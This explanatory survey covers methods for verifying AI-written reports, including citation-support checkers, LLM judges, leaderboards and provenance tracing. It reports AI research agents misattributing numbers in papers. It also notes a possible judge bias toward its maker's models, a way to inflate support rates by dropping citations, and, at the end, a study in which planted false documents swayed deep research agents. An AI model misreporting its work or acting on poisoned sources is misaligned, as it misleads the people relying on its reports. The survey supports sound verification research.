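A solver's result is useful to other people only if they can verify it. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) proposes attaching machine-checkable certificates to a model's output. Each certificate contains a proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, and a list of the assumptions the proof depends on. The recipient can check the proof with Lean without trusting or having access to the model that wrote the answer.

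The certificates prove facts only about calculations. Suppose a medical assistant recommends a drug, and 95% of the claims in its answer have support, but the drug's label contradicts the claim that the dose is safe for the patient's kidneys. The answer would pass a check that counts only supported claims. Koomullil's certificate also counts contradicted claims, and proves that the system blocks any answer in which they exceed a set limit. The system can then release the largest part of the answer that it can certify and log what it removed. But the proof assumes that a language model has correctly split the answer into claims and identified the ones the label contradicts.

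In a trial on questions with planted contradictions, the system caught all of them and wrongly blocked 6.4% of good answers. A simpler method based on similarity scores had to block 26.6% of good answers to catch as many. These figures measure the whole system, including the language model's judgments. Koomullil also revised the hypotheses twice before the final version of the trial. In another trial, certificates for an AI agent's actions blocked 67% of unsafe actions, short of the 95% target, because the rules defining an unsafe action were incomplete.

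For the memo, a certificate could prove that 150 and 80 don't make 240, but a one-line script can also show that. Certificates would be more useful when a document passes between organizations and each needs to know which checks the last one ran and under what assumptions. Koomullil designed a summary card with this information to accompany every answer. Code exists for 22 types of certificate, but the card is still a specification, and its two worked examples use made-up figures.

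## Whether the source supports the claim

The memo's claim that a gain in homework completion lasted two years has passed every check so far, because the study it cites exists and nothing else in the memo conflicts with the claim. To find the error, a checker has to open the study and decide whether it supports the claim.

In *Lab Notes*, Sadeghi and Khajavi describe CiteVerify, a checker for AI-written physics reports that gives one of three verdicts on whether a source supports a claim. The source *supports* the claim if it contains clear evidence for it, and *contradicts* the claim if it contains conflicting information. The verdict is *insufficient evidence* if the source is on the right topic but doesn't directly support the claim. The first verdict certifies that the claim matches its source, and the other two flag the claim. If the checker can't open the source, it should abstain.

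Contradictions are rare. CiteVerify found 86 among 4,611 pairs of claims and citations, or just under 2%. Some checkers therefore merge "contradicted" and "insufficient evidence" into a single verdict of "not supported". An editor then can't tell from the verdict whether a claim is contradicted and has to be corrected, or lacks sufficient evidence and may only need a better source.

A cited source must support the claim itself as well as be relevant to it. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese legal research reports, fails a citation if the law or case only shares the claim's topic. A claim can also be true even if the cited source doesn't support it. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI-written report which stated that Amazon had about 10.6 billion shares outstanding. Other evidence confirmed the figure, but the cited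 page didn't mention it. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, prompts its judge to give separate verdicts on the citation and the fact. The judge may use any evidence supplied to assess the fact, but only the originally cited sources to assess the citation.

### Paraphrases, rounding, joint evidence and quotations

The definition is easy to apply when a claim repeats its source word for word. The following invented examples are harder.

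A source can support a claim that is worded differently, as long as the meaning is the same. For example, a source reporting that pupils with a tutor "completed twice as many assignments" supports a memo's statement that the tutor group's homework completion was double. The verification prompt in *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026), a test of AI-written cryptocurrency analysis, also accepts a match in meaning.

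Rounded figures are harder to check. If a source gives 31.4%, most readers would accept "about 31%", but a language model may not. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Llama 3.3 marked claims false for any rounding until the researchers changed its prompt. Haque and colleagues allow a difference of 1%, but that rule would still reject "about 31%", because 31 differs from 31.4 by 1.3%. A better test is whether the source's figure rounds to the one in the claim.

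Some claims need two sources. Suppose a memo says "three-quarters of the district's schools use the tutor" and cites two pages, one reporting that the district has 40 schools and the other that 30 of them use the tutor. The pages support the claim only when combined. *CompareDR*'s prompt allows such joint evidence as long as the judge doesn't supply a missing premise, and tells the judge to give a verdict of "partial" to a source that supports only one component. When a conclusion draws on many sources, the judge also has to check whether it goes beyond the evidence.

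A source may also quote someone else. If a news article quotes the tutor's manufacturer as saying that marks rose by a fifth, the article supports "The manufacturer says marks rose by a fifth". It supports "Marks rose by a fifth" only if the journalist confirmed the figure. A checker that looks only for matching words would pass both claims.

### Small models trained to check support

One kind of checker is a fairly small model trained on pairs of documents and claims, each labeled by whether the claim follows from the document. The model then scores new pairs. AlignScore, an influential example from 2023, was trained on 4.7 million examples from 15 entailment datasets, according to *CHI* (2026).

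Developers now often generate the examples with language models. In *InFi-Check* (2026), several models write and rewrite a claim that a document supports, and link it to the supporting sentences. A program then makes one faulty version of the claim for each type of error and keeps the original as the correct example, which gives ten examples per document. *ThinknCheck* (2026) trained a model with only 1 billion parameters on about 24,000 examples to write out its reasoning before the verdict.

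The public leaderboard LLM-AggreFact compares checkers on 29,320 human-labeled claims from 11 datasets. It ranks them by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of supported claims they pass and the share of unsupported claims they catch. Guessing would score 50%. In November 2026, the top five were all *decision models*, a new type of model that answers a set question with a probability instead of text. The best, nimble-v4-max, scored 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report the same score in *GauntletScore* for their own system, which combines three models' answers.

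When used alone, two commercial decision models in that system each passed about 89% of supported claims but caught only about 67% of unsupported ones. In a report with 1,000 claims, 100 of them unsupported, a checker with those rates would catch 67 and miss 33. It would also flag 99 supported claims, so only about 40% of its flags would be right.

Scores also varied widely around the average, depending on the type of text. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, none of the leading systems scored above 61%. The leading single models scored only 64% to 68% on summaries of full-length news articles.

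According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), existing checkers can detect a swapped name or an added "not", but have trouble with changed quantities (such as two years instead of two months), reversed causes and events in the wrong order. *CHI* points out that a single score doesn't show the editor what kind of error to look for.

Small models are useful mainly because they are cheap. Hobbs and Hinson describe a panel of ten small open models that cost about 1/64 as much as a frontier model and had a balanced accuracy 2.9 points lower.

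### Language models as judges

The other kind of checker is an LLM judge, which needs a prompt but no special training. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) publish the prompt they used at the accounting firm PwC. It includes the claim and the text of the cited page, and instructs the judge to check whether the claim's facts, numbers and dates appear on the page and whether anything there contradicts them. The judge outputs 1 if the page supports the claim, or 0 if the facts are "contradicted, missing, or unverifiable", with an explanation.

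Leung and colleagues tested eight judges on a report covering 25 topics, including calculus and penguins. They had altered about 60% of its claims, for instance by changing dates or swapping cause and effect. One altered claim was that the Taylor series is a finite sum, although the cited textbook describes it as infinite. Six language models labelled the 624 pairs of claims and citations, and a person reviewed every label. Only 18.4% of the pairs were labelled as supported, so many of the unaltered claims evidently lacked support too.

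The judges rejected most of the altered claims, from about 86% for the subtlest changes to nearly 100% for the most obvious. Their main mistake was rejecting supported claims, which an editor would then have to recheck. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of the supported claims and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%.

More expensive judges weren't reliably better at deciding whether a source supports a claim. Claude Opus 4.6 cost 49 times as much per verdict as GPT-OSS-120B, the cheapest judge, and had the highest F1 for support (0.750 against 0.649), but the confidence intervals of all eight judges overlapped. The test used only one report, which two of the judges had helped label, so it can't show which judge is best.

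Larger models can also be less likely to give a definite verdict. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the models judging claims could answer "not enough information". A model with 27 billion parameters gave that answer for 151 claims, compared with 93 for a model with 9 billion. The larger model recognized only 44 of the 105 supported claims as supported, while the smaller one recognized 72. When the larger model did give a definite verdict, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the smaller model.

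Checkers can save time by reading less of each source. CiteVerify first gives its judge only a paper's abstract and retrieves the full text if the abstract doesn't settle the question. The tool took an average of 4.8 seconds per pair, or about eight minutes for a report. But an abstract may omit the conditions attached to a result.

### Summaries and their sources

A summary is simpler to check than a research report because its source is the text it summarizes. Vectara, a company that sells AI search tools, runs a leaderboard for which each language model must summarize more than 7,700 articles using only the information in each one. A trained checker called HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

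Greater general ability evidently doesn't guarantee more faithful summaries. According to Hobbs and Hinson, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2% on 22 October 2026. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a lower rate than all four, at 5.6%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

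These rates are percentages of summaries, not sentences, so a rate of 12% doesn't mean that 12% of the statements are wrong. They also include HHEM's own mistakes. If HHEM wrongly rejected 5% of faithful summaries, a model that never made an error would have a measured hallucination rate of 5%. Vectara's announcement of the leaderboard doesn't give HHEM's error rate on these articles.

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark uses LLM judges instead. Models answer requests about long documents, and an answer fails if even one claim lacks support in the document or if it is too vague to be useful. The usefulness requirement stops models from scoring well by saying almost nothing. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, GPT-5 69.6% and Claude Opus 4.5 62.1%. According to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest, GPT-5.2 led in March 2026 with 76.17%.

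The benchmark uses two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. On 320 answers that people also rated, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human ratings 76% of the time and GPT-5 72%. Since 79% of the answers were faithful, a judge that passed every answer would have agreed more often, but it would have caught none of the unfaithful ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught about half of those and GPT-5 about two-thirds. A difference of a few points between models on this benchmark therefore means little.

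Human ratings can also be wrong. In *Averaging Bias*, five language models rechecked, sentence by sentence, summaries that people had labelled faithful. In one collection, drawn from LLM-AggreFact, all five flagged at least one sentence in 40% of these summaries. In three others the share was 2% to 14%. A person reviewed a sample of the flagged sentences and confirmed that 50% to 89% were unfaithful, depending on the collection. People seem to accept a summary if most of it is right, so some of what benchmarks count as checker errors may be mistakes in the human labels.

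### Citations in reports by 14 models

In a research report, each claim may have a different source, so a checker first has to match claims with citations. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, describe a program that does this without a language model. It works on reports in Markdown, a simple format for marking headings and links:

1. It tidies the spacing and removes any blocks of code, which might contain something that looks like a citation.
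2. It breaks the document into a tree of its parts and finds the citations, which may be numbers, footnotes or links.
3. It splits the text into sentences and attaches each citation to its sentence. A citation at the end of a passage also applies to the uncited sentences before it.

The program then retrieves every cited page and applies three tests. Link Works passes a citation if the page opens. In Relevant Content, an LLM judge decides whether the page is on the same topic as the claim. In Fact Check, a judge decides whether the page supports the claim's facts, and gives 0 if they are contradicted, absent or uncertain.

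Onweller and colleagues ran these tests on reports by 14 models with web search. The "cited reports" column gives the share of requests for which the model produced a report with valid citations.

| Model | Cited reports | Working links | Relevant pages | Supported facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
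| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
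| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of claims passed Fact Check. A reader who clicks a few links and sees pages on the right topic could easily overestimate how well the sources support the report.

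Onweller and colleagues also varied the limit on tool calls, such as searches, for two of the models. When the limit rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. At every limit, more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were relevant. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources. Another possibility is that longer searches lead to more detailed sentences, which are harder for any one page to support in full.

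### How far to trust those support rates

The method could understate support. The relevance judge was given only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues don't state whether the same limit applied to Fact Check. If it did, any fact further down the page would have been counted as absent.

The matching rules are strict as well. A citation at the end of a paragraph may be meant to support only the last sentence, but the program tests it against the earlier ones too. It also checks each citation separately, so the claim that three-quarters of a district's schools use the tutor would fail twice, once for each cited page. A sentence fails if even one detail is unsupported.

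To calibrate the Fact Check judge, people reviewed only 50 to 100 of its verdicts, and the paper doesn't report how often they agreed. Even if they had agreed with 45 out of 50, the judge's true accuracy could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. Later tests by Leung and colleagues, from the same team, suggest that the judge may reject supported claims more often than it passes unsupported ones. If it rejected 30% of supported claims and passed 5% of unsupported ones, the measured support rate would be 54% when the true rate was 75%.

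The sample may also be smaller than it appears. The paper gives a total of 130 queries, but no whole number of reports out of 130 rounds to 83.3%. All 14 percentages in the "cited reports" column are possible with a total of 30. If each model answered only 30 queries, Pixtral Large's support rate comes from five reports.

These problems make the exact rates doubtful, but they don't explain why support fell so far as searches increased, because the same tests applied throughout. The gap between relevance and support is also too large to dismiss. Even if a judge had wrongly rejected 30% of GPT-5 Mini's supported claims and never passed an unsupported one, only 56% of the model's claims would actually be supported, while 87% of its pages were relevant.

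### Financial reports

Haque and colleagues, at JPMorganChase, studied reports that four deep research agents wrote on 25 large American companies. The agents followed the report formats of two financial firms, A and B. GPT-5 extracted the claims, and another model compared each one with the page it cited. Their table separates claims the checker did not find in the source from those it could not check because the link was inaccessible, was too general or led to a page that changes.

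| Agent | Format A: not in source | Format A: could not check | Format B: not in source | Format B: could not check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11.2% | 2.9% | 10.8% | 6.1% |
| Perplexity | 18.5% | 5.9% | 17.2% | 1.7% |
| Gemini | 17.3% | 13.1% | 11.7% | 43.3% |
| Grok | 34.1% | 12.7% | 45.7% | 13.7% |

Haque and colleagues write that 10% to 20% of claims could not be verified from their citations. The figures for OpenAI's agent, 14% and 17%, fall in that range, but adding the two columns gives 30% and 55% for Gemini and 47% and 59% for Grok. Claims with numbers usually did worse than other claims.

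A wrong claim needs a different correction from a wrong citation. One report dated the end of a British investigation into Amazon to February 2024, but the cited government page gave 3 November, so the date needed correcting. Another correctly stated that Synopsys was buying Ansys for about $35 billion, but it cited a press release at an address that had never existed, so the claim needed a new source.

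OpenAI's agent had support rates of 83% and 86%, much higher than those of the OpenAI models in the PwC study, even though it ran on o3, which is older than any of them. The studies used different tasks, judges and ways of extracting claims, so the gap doesn't show that o3 cites sources more accurately. Support rates are comparable only when they come from the same checker and similar reports.

### Checking the two-year claim

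Suppose the study that the memo cites includes this invented passage:

> Pupils with the tutor completed 62% of their homework, compared with 31% in the other group. We followed both groups for two months, and the difference remained at the end.

For the two claims in the memo's sentence, a checker with three verdicts should return the following:

```
claim:    the tutor doubled homework completion
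verdict:  supports
evidence: "62% of their homework, compared with 31%"

claim:    the increase lasted two years
verdict:  insufficient evidence
evidence: "We followed both groups for two months"
```

The study doesn't contradict the claim about duration, because the increase could have continued after the researchers stopped measuring it. If the memo had stated that the researchers followed the pupils for two years, the verdict would be "contradicts". The editor can fix the sentence by changing "lasted two years" to "was still present after two months".

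A relevance test would pass both claims, since the study is about the right tutor and outcome. Fact Check would probably score the whole sentence 0 without identifying the correct part. If the judge were given only an abstract that left out the follow-up period, it could still return "insufficient evidence", but it could not quote a passage showing the editor what to correct.

### Claims without a citation

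The memo also includes the uncited claim "Most districts now use such tutors". A support checker has no source to compare it with, so it can only report that the citation is missing. *CryptoAnalystBench* uses a prompt to distinguish claims that lack a necessary citation from those that don't need one, and to check whether any of the sources the writer already had would support the claim.

In the PwC study, the support rate covers only sentences that the program has matched with a citation. A writer could therefore raise the rate by deleting the citations from weak claims, even though this would make the report harder to check.

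Reports by people can be hard to check for the same reason. Haque and colleagues wanted to compare the AI-written reports with ones by professional analysts, but the analysts often gave no citations, so the researchers had a language model search the web for evidence instead. The model confirmed 76% of the claims in firm A's reports, could not verify 19% and classed 5% as wrong, often because of rounding or conflicting evidence. These figures measure whether the claims agree with what the model found online, so they can't be compared with the agents' support rates.

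## Where each statement and number came from

The memo's main result is an effect of 0.31. The memo cites no published study for this figure because the evidence is in the agent's own data files. A search of those files will find 0.31, but for a different subgroup of pupils. To catch the error, a checker has to establish the figure's *provenance*, meaning the source, file or calculation it came from.

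Where a figure came from is a separate question from whether a source supports it. An agent may take a figure from the wrong row even though its log records exactly which row it used. It may also give a correct figure from memory, in which case a source supports the figure but there is no record of where the agent got it. For a research result, a checker has to show that the number came from the experiment the sentence describes.

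### Real numbers attached to the wrong result

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied papers from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine AI agents each worked on 15 open research problems in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. The benchmark's organizers released all 135 submissions with the agents' code, logs and result files. An LLM judge, GPT-6 Astra, had checked each submission four times, giving 540 judgments. Of the 135 submissions, 21 passed its integrity test.

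The researchers reanalyzed those judgments one criterion at a time. The papers failed 52% of the checks on whether the text matched the code and 38% of the checks on whether numbers could be traced to recorded results. One paper reported 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320. Signs of outright cheating were rare. For example, only 1% of the checks for hard-coded values failed.

These verdicts don't show whether an unsupported number was invented or came from the wrong place, so the researchers labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 submissions by hand. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, 158 were traceable to the result the paper described, 47 appeared in the agent's files only as a different quantity, and 6 had no source there. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were in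 the agent's files but belonged to something else. Some papers gave a standard deviation as a mean, a rival method's score as the new method's, or the result of one run as the average of several.

The estimate may understate how often numbers were invented. The files hold so many numbers that a made-up figure will often match one by chance. When the researchers slightly altered the reported numbers, 88% of the altered values still appeared in the files. Some of the 47 could therefore be inventions. For instance, one paper's "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 matched only a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. But the researchers found only a few matches as unrelated as that, and chance is a less likely explanation when a paper reports a rival method's score as the new method's.

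In either case, searching the files for a number is a poor check. It accepted 95% of the unsupported claims in one part of the sample and 87% in the other.

### Matching a number to its result

The checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built uses no language model:

1. It extracts numbers from the paper, skipping whole numbers, and records the words around each one. For a number in a table, these are the row label, column heading and caption.
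2. It lists every number in the result files and logs, along with its labels. It ignores the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes, since a number written there isn't evidence that an experiment produced it.
3. It finds the entries that round to the number in the paper. For example, 0.87487 in a file matches 0.8749.
4. It scores how well the words around the number fit the labels of each matching entry, and keeps the best score.
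5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 for up to ten *decoys*, which are nearby values that the paper doesn't report. For 0.8749, they run from 0.8739 to 0.8759.
6. It certifies the number if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's.

The score in step 4 depends on how many words the claim and the entry share:

score = shared words / (√(different words in both together) × √(words in the claim))

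One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits, which matched an entry labelled `half_chain_entropy_bits`. The match scored 0.38 and beat every decoy, so the checker certified it. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That number appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored only 0.11, so the checker did not certify it. The human labels agreed with the checker in both cases.

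The decoys protect against coincidental matches. In a file full of similar results, a wrong number can easily match an entry with a plausible label. The checker certified 1.3% of the deliberately altered values, but would have certified 18.9% without the decoy test.

### Checking the memo's effect

Suppose the memo says "For weaker readers, the tutor raised test scores, with an effect of 0.31", and the agent's results file contains these invented entries:

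```
results.json
weaker_readers.test_scores.effect     0.18
stronger_readers.test_scores.effect   0.31
```

The sentence has seven words, leaving out words such as "the" and "for". The entry for 0.31 has six, counting the file name. They share four ("readers", "test", "scores" and "effect") and have nine different words in total, so the score is 4 / (√9 × √7), or 0.50. None of the decoys, which run from 0.21 to 0.41, is in the file, so the checker certifies the wrong figure.

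The checker makes this mistake because it checks only entries with the same number as the sentence. The entry for weaker readers fits the sentence better, with a score of 0.67, but the checker skips it because its value is 0.18. A program that found the best-fitting label first and then compared the numbers would flag the sentence.

### "Not verified" does not mean "false"

Such mistakes were uncommon in the labelled sample. The checker certified 85 claims, of which 78 were traceable, a precision of 92%. The sample deliberately over-represented certified claims, and the researchers estimate that the checker would certify about a quarter of all claims in the papers.

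Of the 126 claims it did not certify, 80 were also traceable. A claim may go uncertified because, for instance, its sentence reports several numbers and shares too few words with any one entry. An editor who treated every uncertified number as false would be wrong about 63% of them. A missing certificate is therefore closer to an abstention than to a finding of error, and a person should review the number.

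Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the evidence the human annotators saw. The table compares the methods on 129 claims not used to tune them, 94 of which were traceable.

| Method | Claims passed | Passed claims that are traceable | Share of traceable claims passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the number anywhere in the files | 127 | 94 (74%) | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 (89%) | 97% |
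| The checker | 57 | 51 (89%) | 54% |
| The checker and Claude both pass it | 52 | 51 (98%) | 54% |

Claude found far more of the traceable claims than the checker did, but across the whole labelled sample it also passed 19 of the 53 unsupported claims, while the checker passed 7. The researchers suggest letting the checker certify the claims it can and using a language model to sort the rest for human review.

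All the labels came from two members of the research team, who agreed on 94% of the 48 claims they both labelled. That figure includes four labels that one of them had revised to follow the written rules. The checker also needs machine-readable result files with descriptive labels, which many business reports don't have.

### A second judge passes twice as many papers

The benchmark's integrity verdicts came from a single judge, GPT-6 Astra, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions again with the same instructions and criteria. GPT-6 Astra had passed 6 of the 30. Claude passed 12, including 7 that GPT-6 Astra had failed, and failed 1 that GPT-6 Astra had passed.

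Each judge repeated at least 93% of its verdicts on individual criteria when it graded a submission more than once. But the judges agreed with each other on only 82%, so a judge can evidently be consistent without being right. Nobody settled the disagreements by hand, so the experiment doesn't show which judge was more accurate.

Both judges found the fewest problems in papers by OpenAI's agents, then Anthropic's, then those built on open-weight models. Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents. This could mean it favours its maker's models, but with only 30 submissions the difference could be chance. The judges also ran in different software, which may have affected their verdicts.

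A judge can miss problems by looking at too few numbers. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, applied only two or three criteria about numbers to each paper. It gave the agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 almost the same integrity score as one of OpenAI's agents, but the checker certified only 14% of the Claude agent's numbers and 63% of the OpenAI agent's. This may be because the Claude agent's headline figures were sound and many of its other numbers were not, though the researchers have not confirmed this.

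### Checking what a number refers to

The same kind of error occurs in finance. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents how many shares in the games company Take-Two Interactive the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which is in the official filings but is the holding of only one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

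NumTrace checks a number's value and its *binding* separately. The value is right if the digits and arithmetic match the source, and the binding is right if the number refers to the company, quantity, period, unit and scope that the claim describes. A binding check would catch the memo's error because the 0.31 refers to stronger readers.

Zhu and colleagues tested three agents on 540 questions about company filings. For each agent, 68% to 82% of failing claims had the right value but the wrong binding. These include calculations carried out correctly but with the wrong inputs or formula. Excluding claims that failed only because a correct calculation gave a different answer from the reference, the range is 54% to 72%. For questions about the holdings of a whole group, about 91% of claims had the right value, but fewer than half had the right binding.

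Binding is hard to check automatically. The researchers found 18 kinds of error in their scoring program, and fixing them raised Claude Opus 5.5's pass rate on binding from 71% to 94%, although its answers had not changed. A financial analyst's review suggests that about 20% of the program's remaining fail verdicts on binding are wrong, as are 5% of its passes. The program also relies on reference answers the researchers prepared in advance, and a new report has no such answers.

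### Following a claim back through earlier drafts

An agent often writes a report in stages. For example, it might take notes on each study, combine the notes into a summary and write a memo from the summary. Comparing the memo with the original study can show that a figure such as "two years" is wrong, but not whether the error first appeared in the notes, the summary or the memo.

VeriTrail is a Microsoft Research system for finding that stage. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, represent the writing process as a graph that links each text to the texts it was written from. VeriTrail starts at the final text and works backwards:

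1. It uses Claimify to extract claims from the final text and checks each one separately.
2. A language model looks through the texts used to write the final one and selects sentences that bear on the claim. The model returns the numbers of those sentences and a summary of what they say. The program discards any number that doesn't exist, so the selected sentences can't be invented, but this doesn't protect against mistakes in the summary.
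3. A language model decides whether the evidence fully supports the claim, does not fully support it, or is inconclusive.
4. VeriTrail moves back a stage and repeats the check. If the claim had support, it follows only the texts that supplied evidence. If not, it goes back from every text it has just checked, in case it overlooked something.
5. It stops when it reaches the original sources, or after a set number of failures in a row.

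Suppose the memo's summary and notes both say two years, but the study says two months. The two-year claim passes against the summary and the notes, then fails against the study. VeriTrail would place the error in the notes because they are the earliest text that supports the claim.

Microsoft's *VeriTrail* overview describes an answer that blamed slow car sales in China partly on the difficulty of repairing electric car batteries. The text behind the answer said only that battery disposal and repair "may" contribute to slow sales. The claim failed at both stages that VeriTrail checked, so VeriTrail traced the error to the final answer.

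Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers to questions about 1,479 news articles. The table compares it with other ways of detecting unsupported claims. VeriTrail and the passage search used GPT-4o.

| Method | Books: unsupported claims caught | Books: flags that are right | News: unsupported claims caught | News: flags that are right |
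|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stopping after one failure | 86.5% | 44.1% | 89.8% | 55.1% |
| VeriTrail, stopping after three failures in a row | 70.8% | 75.6% | 55.9% | 84.5% |
| Model given the 15 most similar passages | 69.8% | 39.6% | 57.5% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro given all the sources | 31.2% | 33.7% | 70.1% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini given as much of the sources as fits | 17.7% | 68.0% | 29.1% | 60.7% |

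Stopping after one failure catches more unsupported claims, but about half of the flags are wrong. Requiring three failures in a row makes the flags much more reliable but misses more errors. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better when given all the sources at once, but that still wouldn't show where an error entered.

The annotators judged only whether the final claims had support, so the table doesn't measure how often VeriTrail identifies the right stage. VeriTrail works only if the agent has saved every intermediate text, and one of the tests involved more than 100,000 pieces of text on average. Microsoft says VeriTrail is for research use only.

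### Recording provenance from the start

Tracing would be easier if AI agents recorded the origin of each statement as they wrote. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published a standard format for such records, called PROV, in 2013. It describes *entities* such as files and charts, the *activities* that use or produce them, and the *agents* (people, organizations or programs) responsible.

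W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. The chart's provenance records show that someone at a chart company combined a government dataset with a list of regions and drew the chart from the result. The blogger now knows which files and steps to examine, but not whether the chart is right. Similar records for the memo could correctly trace 0.31 to `results.json` without revealing that the number describes the wrong pupils.

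Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, therefore propose recording how each piece of evidence relates to each claim, including whether it supports or contradicts it. They would judge a research agent on four measures:

- Coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to a source.
- Soundness is the share of citations in which the source supports the claim.
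- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the agent reports.
- Audit effort is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

Soundness is a separate measure because coverage alone could reward an agent for attaching irrelevant sources to its claims. The proposal is a specification, illustrated with an example of three claims and four sources.

Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, specify a record for each claim. It contains the claim's text, a link to the evidence and, where possible, the exact field and value the agent used. If a draft reports 87.4 and the linked results table has 84.7, a checker would record a failed check with both numbers. Every claim in the final text must have linked evidence, a failed check or an explicit "unsupported" label. The records can be converted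 to PROV format. They have not built the checker, and they acknowledge that a record can accurately preserve a bad judgment.

Many research agents don't leave the records such a checker would need. Ding and colleagues found that developers had released the code for 83% of the 24 working systems in their survey, but had released the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

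### Inserting numbers instead of typing them

Software can also insert numbers directly from the data so that the model doesn't have to type them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect this to prevent most of the misattributions they found. Records written by people also need links between values and their sources. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook used by humans* (2026) describes a notebook in which people had typed in the values, even those that matched an attached data file. One entry had two conflicting pairs of hardness and stiffness measurements, and nothing showed which pair was current.

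Several working systems link numbers to their origins. One of them, *data-to-paper*, described in *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (2024), writes papers that link each number to the lines of code that produced it. If a value is missing, the model must write "[unknown]", and the system abandons the whole research run.

*Vibe-Trading* (2026) presents a financial agent that must declare where the numbers in its answers came from. A program compares each declared number with the run or field it refers to, and recalculates figures derived from others. Files the model has written or edited don't count as evidence, so the agent can't verify a figure by first saving it to a file. The check doesn't cover every unit or financial interpretation.

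In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, Solatorio (2025) of the World Bank moved the check into the software that displays the text. The model tags each number with the identifier of a data record, and the software shows a "verified" mark only if the number matches that record under a stated rule. For example, if the record gives the Philippines' 2024 economic growth as 5.7%, "6%" passes only if the rule allows rounding to a whole number. The model can't fake the mark by writing "verified" in its text. Solatorio implemented this in a chat application and proved that every marked number matches a record. But numbers without an identifier stay unmarked even if they are correct, so the system is useful only if the model tags most of its numbers.

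A verified mark doesn't show that the agent chose the right record. If the memo's agent had linked its sentence about weaker readers to the record for stronger readers, 0.31 would have matched that record and been marked verified. The mistake would at least be easier to find, because anyone who opened the link would see the words "stronger readers".

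## Whether the claim is true

To find out whether the memo's uncited sentence "Most districts now use such tutors" is true, a checker has to look for evidence that the memo doesn't mention. This kind of search is also useful for cited claims, because the cited source may be wrong.

### When the source is wrong

Sources go out of date. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, give an example from medicine. A 2011 study found no increase in serious cardiovascular events among adults taking ADHD medication, but newer studies with longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. A support check covers only the studies a report cites, so a report that cited only the 2011 study would pass, as would one whose author had picked only studies that suited the conclusion.

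A single false source can also mislead an AI agent. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) chose a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks. They had a language model write documents supporting each conclusion, and put these among the pages that deep research agents could retrieve. No report adopted the false conclusion without these documents, but when one was included, an average of 54.7% of reports endorsed it across six combinations of agent and model.

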